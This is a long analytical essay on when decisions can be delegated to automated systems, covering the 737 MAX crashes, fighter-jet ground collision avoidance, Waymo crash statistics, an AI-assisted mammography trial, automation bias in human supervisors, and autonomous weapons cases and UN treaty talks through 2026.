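In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were trying to stop software called MCAS from pushing the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to do this if a sensor showed the aircraft pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, a false reading from a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, a similar malfunction caused an Ethiopian Airlines jet to crash less than five months later, killing all 157 on board.

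The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit suggested turning off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail stabiliser, and the crew landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also turned the motor off, but too late for this to help, because the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames flawed design, poor oversight by the regulator and false assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. The report also found that Boeing hid the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called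 it partisan. But Indonesia's investigators had already criticised MCAS's reliance on one sensor, one of nine contributing factors described in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). They also faulted the crew's performance, the airline's maintenance and Boeing's assumptions about pilots, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*.

Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS if it went wrong. Years before the crashes, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

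A better rule than always obeying the machine or always overriding it is to give control to whoever has the better information in the time available, and designers have to work out in advance who that will be. At Überlingen, the pilots should have obeyed TCAS, which had data from both aircraft, while the controller had a degraded radar picture and too much to do. Control should have gone to the pilots in the 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS was acting on one bad reading that their other instruments contradicted.

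Moral agency would not have prevented any of these crashes. Even if MCAS had cared about the passengers, it would have pushed the nose down, because the only sensor it used indicated that this would save them.

### Taking control from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, can take control of some fighter jets without the pilot's approval to prevent a crash. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains that when a crash is close, the system first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, pulls it into a steep climb and then returns control. Pilots can override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

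In one case, a student pilot fainted during a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he could not respond. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive.

The system's engineers gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would probably turn off a system that kept taking over when they were in no danger. Intervening earlier would leave more room for error but would also interrupt more safe flights. People made that trade-off before the system entered service.

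By 2010, testers of an automatic ground collision avoidance system had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop it, and each save they count depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is fairly safe for an unconscious pilot in a steep dive, but less certain for a distracted pilot who might have looked up in time.

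Automatic ground-collision avoidance has a large potential benefit, because collisions with the ground cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilots' deaths (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Delaying the system also did harm. A working version existed in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme and did not begin fitting the system to its F-16s until 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year.

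Auto GCAS overrides a pilot in a matter of life and death, but it is hard to object to morally. The student pilot wanted to live, and the system did what he would have done if he had been conscious. It is like a passer-by pulling someone out of the path of a bus, which nobody would object to even if the passer-by acted by reflex.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo provides most of the evidence on driverless cars, because it publishes its driverless mileage and its competitors do not. A peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo employees wrote the paper and Waymo funded it.

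The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the federal regulator. For human drivers, they used state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven, limited to the same types of vehicle and road in the places where Waymo operated. They found that Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer junction crashes that set off an airbag (76 to 98 per cent). Injury crashes were 92 per cent lower with pedestrians and 82 per cent lower with cyclists and motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

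None of the eleven types of crash became significantly more common. Simpson and Müller's fairness requirement, that everyone's risk should fall, therefore seems to be met for the main groups of road users, though a smaller group, such as people in wheelchairs, could face a higher risk that the figures don't show.

#### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in July 2026. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes, whereas driverless-car companies long had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers therefore counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22 per cent of the 736 they examined (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

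By that standard, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven relatively little there.

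Waymo cars may also be easier for other people to avoid. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in the same study, Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

An average human driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that partly addresses this problem. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have their own safety aids. The published figures do not include a comparison with sober, alert drivers in new cars, which would be a higher standard.

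All of these results come from one company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes, but it compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot show whether the other companies' cars crash more or less often than people do. The results also do not cover systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need a driver to watch the road.

#### Why deaths are hard to compare

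*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US road death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.3, human drivers would average 0.7 deaths over Waymo's 56.7 million miles. Self-driving cars with the same death rate would therefore have a 48 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death.

A fleet would need to drive about 230 million miles without a death, or about 480 million with two deaths, before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it was less deadly than human drivers. Waymo had reached 271.3 million by June 2026, but people have died in crashes that involved its cars, and it is not always clear how to count them. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver killed someone by hitting a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The national death rate also includes fast rural roads, where Waymo hardly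 operates, so it may be the wrong standard for a city taxi.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they give an earlier indication of safety. Waymo's own figures, relayed by EVwire, show 94 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over more than 220 million miles, or about 3 crashes instead of 48. These figures agree in direction with the insurance institute's, but outsiders have not yet checked them to the same standard.

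#### What crash rates leave out

Crash figures leave out bad driving that doesn't cause a collision. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the insurance institute's study did not count the times when Waymo cars passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. Someone may die because an ambulance arrives late, and the crash figures would not include that death.

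Driverless taxis may also add traffic, just as cheap weapons may add attacks. Streetsblog USA cites a report that Waymo cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. But if the crash rate is 68 per cent lower, the total distance driven would have to more than triple before crashes increased, so the extra traffic is a stronger reason to worry about congestion than about safety.

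### Choosing which mammograms get a second look

In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, software did something closer to ranking people's interests. Two radiologists normally examine every mammogram in Sweden. Kristina Lång and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this arrangement or to one in which software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then examined the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two examined those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

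Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the software group. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of cancers that came to light between screenings, many of which are aggressive or were missed the first time. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse, though the trial has not shown that it reduces deaths.

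Most women had their images read by one radiologist instead of two because a machine with no understanding of what cancer is like gave them a low score. It is hard to see how this wronged them, since radiologists still looked at every image and cancers were no more likely to be missed. The doctors who designed the trial chose the cut-off score, which was the decision that needed moral judgement.

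The averages could still hide an injustice, as they did for the farmers with irrigation pipes. If the software gave low scores to tumours in one group of women, those women would lose the second radiologist they needed. Hospitals can guard against this only by checking the results for each group separately.

### Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

Human supervisors' attention drifts, as it did in Uber's test car in Arizona, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that many drivers of partly automated cars also trust the technology too much. Human supervision can therefore fail, although many people would feel safer with it.

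In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to problems, and the researchers told them that the gauges were completely reliable but the computer was not. When the computer missed a problem, these students noticed it 59 per cent of the time, while students without a computer noticed it 97 per cent of the time. About two thirds of the students with a computer followed its instruction when the gauges contradicted it.

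Experts do the same. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Moderate | 81 per cent | 25 per cent |
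| Most | 82 per cent | 46 per cent |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. They might have done better in a clinic, where a mistake could harm a patient.

Supervisors may also lose the skills they need. A Polish study in 2025 found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22 per cent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop.

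A supervisor can make results worse even if she catches many errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. Its supervisor corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrules the machine in 2 per cent of the 980 cases it got right. The total number of errors rises from 20 to about 30. To reduce the total, she would have to overrule fewer than about 1 per cent of the correct decisions. A more accurate machine is harder for a supervisor to improve on because it leaves her fewer errors to correct.

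### A few seconds to object

Besides accuracy, a reason to involve a person is that she can take moral responsibility for the decision, but only if she considers the reasons for and against it. The most experienced radiologist in Dratsch's study could do that, because she had the image in front of her, time to study it and the authority to disagree. Someone who has four seconds to stop a machine, and who sees only what it shows her, cannot weigh those reasons, so if she lets it go ahead she is responsible in name only.

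When a Tupolev airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in 2002, the Zurich controller responsible for them was working alone, under an arrangement his managers had tolerated for years. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev went to the controller's home and killed him. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, which The National Law Review reported in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August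 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt because separate laws govern them.

The duty is sensible, but awareness is a weak remedy. In a later experiment, people whom Skitka's group had warned about over-reliance followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many of the problems that the computer had failed to flag. Adding a second person didn't help either. To find out whether oversight works, a regulator should plant errors, as Dratsch did, and count how many the supervisors catch.

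### Decisions that people can reasonably delegate

The case for delegating a decision to a machine is strongest when everyone affected wants the same result. The pilots and passengers over Überlingen all wanted to avoid a collision, so the only question was who or what was better placed to prevent it. When people's interests conflict, a moral agent has to decide whose should give way, but can do so in advance by setting a general rule. Doctors chose the cut-off in the Swedish trial before the first woman arrived, and a city could set the minimum distance that driverless cars must leave when they pass a cyclist. The people who make such rules should have to defend them publicly, because a cyclist has no chance to object when the car applies them.

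Leaving a decision to a machine that follows a rule works only if the rule covers the considerations that matter. A rule that cars must leave a metre and a half when passing a cyclist covers most of what the cyclist could reasonably ask for. No such rule seems adequate for deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator, because one of them may have a reason to get it that nobody anticipated. A doctor could at least recognise it as a reason. She may do no better than a program on average, but a hospital that replaced her with one would lose the only person who could notice that the rule was wrong for this patient.

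People also need to be able to find out how often the machine is wrong in the conditions where they will use it. Waymo's critics and defenders can argue about its crashes because somebody counts them. If nobody can measure a machine's error rate, people have no grounds for preferring it, however good its makers believe it to be. Measuring average performance is not enough, because the 737 MAX flew safely for 17 months before its first crash. Engineers also have to ask what the machine will do when its information is false, and who will be able to tell that the information is false.

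Finally, somebody must be able to withdraw the machine from service. The 737 MAX pilots had minutes to overrule MCAS, while regulators had more than four months between the crash in Indonesia and the one in Ethiopia to ground the plane. Regulators around the world grounded it in March 2019, after the second crash. If they had done so after the first, the 157 people on the flight from Addis Ababa would not have died.

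## Autonomous weapons in use and what states have agreed

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because airlines can't hide a crash, but armies seldom publish what their weapons hit by mistake. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

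Weapons that pick their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at enemy radars it detects. Many warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without human approval. These weapons attract little protest, mainly because they target equipment. People argue more about the cases in this table.

| Case | Who or what made the final selection | Quality of the evidence |
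|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery and a British Tornado, March 2003 | A crew, acting on the software's classification | Good: an official inquiry |
| Patriot battery and an American Hornet, April 2003 | Software, after the crew made its launchers ready | Fair: a detailed later account |
| Kargu-2 drones in Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Poor |
| Drone at Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Software, at a site that people chose | Fair: recovered hardware, examined by one side |
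| Lavender in Gaza, from October 2023 | Officers, from lists that software produced | Fair on the procedure, disputed on how carefully they checked |

### Two Patriot shootings

The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them by how they fly. It can recommend a shot to its crew or fire by itself. On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the software had classified the plane as a radar-homing missile. The crew believed it was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

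Ten days later another battery killed Nathan White, an American navy pilot, over Iraq. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, says in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and got an order to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to shoot.

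The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, nearly a third of the total. A crew that knew the software was right about 99.99 per cent of flights could easily trust its alarms too much.

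Arkin expects machines to behave better than soldiers partly because a robot need not protect itself. The Tornado case also weakens that reason. A Patriot battery has a crew to protect, so its designers had the same reason to make it shoot early that a frightened soldier has.

### What the UN panel reported about Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that government forces had pursued retreating fighters the year before with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems". It gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, as an example. The panel said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. Newspapers around the world then reported that a robot might have autonomously killed someone for the first time.

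The panel had not claimed that. It described what the weapons could do, but did not say which mode they were used in or identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. It wrote that the drones had "remotely engaged" the fighters, which, if anything, suggests that people were flying them. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone could not attack anyone unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in saying so, but nobody has published evidence that it was wrong. Wreckage of a Kargu-2 would show only that someone had used one, since an operator can also fly it manually.

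### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

In the most common kind of AI-assisted attack in Ukraine, a pilot makes the final choice of target through the drone's camera, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The software could still follow the wrong vehicle if a bus drove in front of the truck the pilot had marked. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. She did not find fully autonomous weapons in regular use.

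In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the V2U, a Russian drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself, using an Nvidia computing module. The attack on Zaporizhzhia a year later is stronger evidence than that claim about capability, because the experts had a particular strike to explain and code to examine. The code showed which objects the drone could recognise, but the experts had to infer from where it exploded which of them it picked in its last seconds. A log of the drone's final images would settle the question, if one survived, and an inspection by investigators from a country outside the war might also settle it.

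### Gaza and systems that propose targets

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Their sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. An officer approved each person before an attack, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

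The officers' account suggests that their approval was cursory. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, relays reports that officers often spent only about twenty seconds on a target, that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking fighter. The Israeli army denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts examined each target independently.

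If the officers were right, checking all 37,000 people would have taken one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of those people would have been on the list by mistake. Commanders set the limit of 20 civilian deaths, so no improvement in the software would have changed it.

A commander who sends a machine against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea does not approve the individual strikes, but has already judged nearly everything that matters to them. Rules that apply only when no person approves a target would restrict this commander, but not an officer who approves a strike after spending only twenty seconds on a name and judging very little.

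### What this record can show about Arkin's claim

Arkin's claim is about rates, so testing it would require knowing how many times machines chose targets, how many of those choices were unlawful, and the same two figures for soldiers on similar missions. The public knows of a handful of the machines' mistakes and little else. The drone at Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. That would be a terrible record for ten such drones, but for ten thousand it might be better than the record of Russian gunners.

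Restraint is even harder to count. If a drone recognises a family and flies on, it leaves no evidence, while a bad strike leaves bodies and witnesses. This makes machines look worse than they are. Secrecy makes them look better, since armies can conceal many of their mistakes. Bondar's figures do not help, because they measure how often drones hit the target a pilot chose, not whether it was the right target.

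So the record neither confirms nor refutes Arkin, but it gives a reason to doubt that armies will wait until machines are good enough. If the Ukrainian experts are right, someone sent a machine to a petrol station in a city although it had no known ability to tell combatants from civilians. The Patriot crews had a simpler task, with no civilians on the ground, and the system still failed twice in two weeks.

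### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what he and the delegates said. The elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement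 that the law of war applies to them, a requirement of "control and human judgment", and measures on risk and accountability.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from the previous December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. A Patriot in automatic mode would count, and so would the Zaporizhzhia drone as the experts describe it, but Lavender would not. The draft prohibits using such a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

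Much of this was later cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

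Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning in real time. This bears on the responsibility gap because it would have ruled out weapons of the kind Matthias worried about, which keep learning after testing. In September, France's delegate listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the final report.

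### How much human control

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week of talks, the order changed to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the delegates' responses. Israel objected that the older phrase encouraged readers to think it required human control for as long as the weapon operates. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon needs, and that human judgement is the critical part. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text that followed made clear that humans exercise the control.

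Another proposal would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this would contradict the idea of autonomy, citing an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds. The example is a good one, but the Patriot shootings show the danger of such systems. If a crew has too little time to find out that the software is wrong, somebody has to decide beforehand whether to leave the system in automatic mode while friendly aircraft are overhead.

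The Red Cross took a middle position. It told delegates that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On that reading, a commander can exercise control before launch by choosing a place, a time and a kind of target for which she knows what the weapon will do.

The agreed text allows this, since Italy's delegate said that under it people exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh had warned that such wording could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". The warning seems justified, because whoever sent the drone to the petrol station could claim to have controlled it indirectly, and the claim would not be absurd. The stronger legal complaint against them is that they attacked civilians, which was already a crime.

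### Responsibility stays with people

The December draft says that the law of war imposes obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". It also says that people and states remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

These sentences leave open whether a machine could be a moral agent and whether it might share the blame. The drafters were saying whom the law addresses. A machine with every capacity of a human officer would still have no obligations under the law until states changed it, just as companies became subjects of the law only when legislators made them so because it was useful. The sentences do rule out a state or an officer escaping responsibility by blaming the machine, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

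They don't solve Sparrow's problem, because a treaty can make a commander answerable without making it fair to punish her for something she could not foresee. The provisions that the group removed included those on predictability and traceability, which would have helped more, since a commander who can foresee what a weapon will do can fairly be held responsible for it.

The draft also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which is close to Asaro's position, but it does not call for a new assessment of each target. States have in effect accepted that a person must make the legal judgement and left open how far in advance that person may make it.

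### What the main parties want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty stricter than the experts' draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It also proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A warship remains military, but a bus that may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying children by the afternoon.

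The paper gives mostly practical reasons for protecting people: it is hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not put civilians or wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk, police forces might adopt them, and criminals or armed groups might acquire them. Enough accuracy would address part of the first concern but neither of the others. The paper mentions ethical concerns but does not develop the objection from dignity. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross, used more openly moral language in 2025, when they called the weapons "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" (Human Rights Watch, *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, 2025). Guterres wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

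Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations before the November conference, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a summary of Reuters reporting by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press. Austria's delegate had said in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a binding protocol, which is surprising because its army depends heavily on drones. Ukraine may expect such rules to restrain Russia more than itself.

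Russia's delegate said in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that he saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions. He agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could make their use less harmful. Arkin makes the same argument but attaches conditions to it, which the delegate did not.

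### The American directive and the dispute with Anthropic

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It says the weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and legal review. The appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

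Scholars writing for the Lieber Institute report that American delegates make three arguments against a fixed standard of human control: that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that a fixed standard would handicap an army whose enemies ignore it, and that people remain accountable anyway. The second argument concerns military advantage rather than whether machines may decide to kill, though a state that loses a war to a brutal enemy may think it has moral force. In March 2026 the Americans rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". By September their delegate was praising the group's work on "control and human judgment", which no longer puts "human" before "control".

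The Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar disagreement in 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the department insisted on access for "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. Better engineering could therefore remove his objection. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that referred to its existing policy on human control.

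The phrase "any lawful use" connects that dispute to the talks in Geneva because no treaty specifically prohibits fully autonomous weapons. A contract that permits any lawful use could therefore permit those weapons, subject to the law of war and to the directive, which the department can revise without anyone else's consent.

### The votes of October and November

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. Anews reports that, according to the Red Cross, 163 states used the resolution to call for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding. Support for a treaty is also lower than that figure suggests, since campaigners counted just over 95 countries that spoke in favour of one at the conference in November.

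The conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of the 21st. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed moving to binding rules.

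Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. That is true, but the same states will be able to block such an instrument in 2028 under the same rule. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia never joined either treaty.

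### Why agreement is not proof

A consensus text contains what no state was willing to block, which can differ from what most states believe. In December, for example, the draft's paragraph on manufacturing said that states "shall refrain" from making autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair's explanation that some delegations could not accept "shall", and that "should" risked weakening duties they already had. He deleted the paragraph. The deletion does not mean that states think it acceptable to make such weapons, nor does their removal of the words "ethical considerations" mean that they found ethics irrelevant.

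States' positions also reflect their interests. Those building autonomous weapons tend to say that existing law is enough, and a country gives up little by supporting a ban on weapons it could never afford. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they make a count of votes poor evidence about the arguments. If 163 judges had studied the question separately and reached the same answer, their agreement would be some evidence that it was right, but diplomats follow instructions from governments that consult their allies first.

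States can also change what they agree to when the arguments have not changed. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all announced that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. Mines still could not distinguish soldiers from children, but these governments had decided that the danger to their countries now outweighed the harm mines cause. They might be right, but judging that requires examining the danger and the harm.

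A treaty could still change what it is right to do. Sparrow's argument about respect depends partly on shared customs, and a ban that most countries observed would strengthen them. A commander whose country had promised not to use a weapon would also have a new reason not to use it, even if Arkin turned out to be right about its accuracy.
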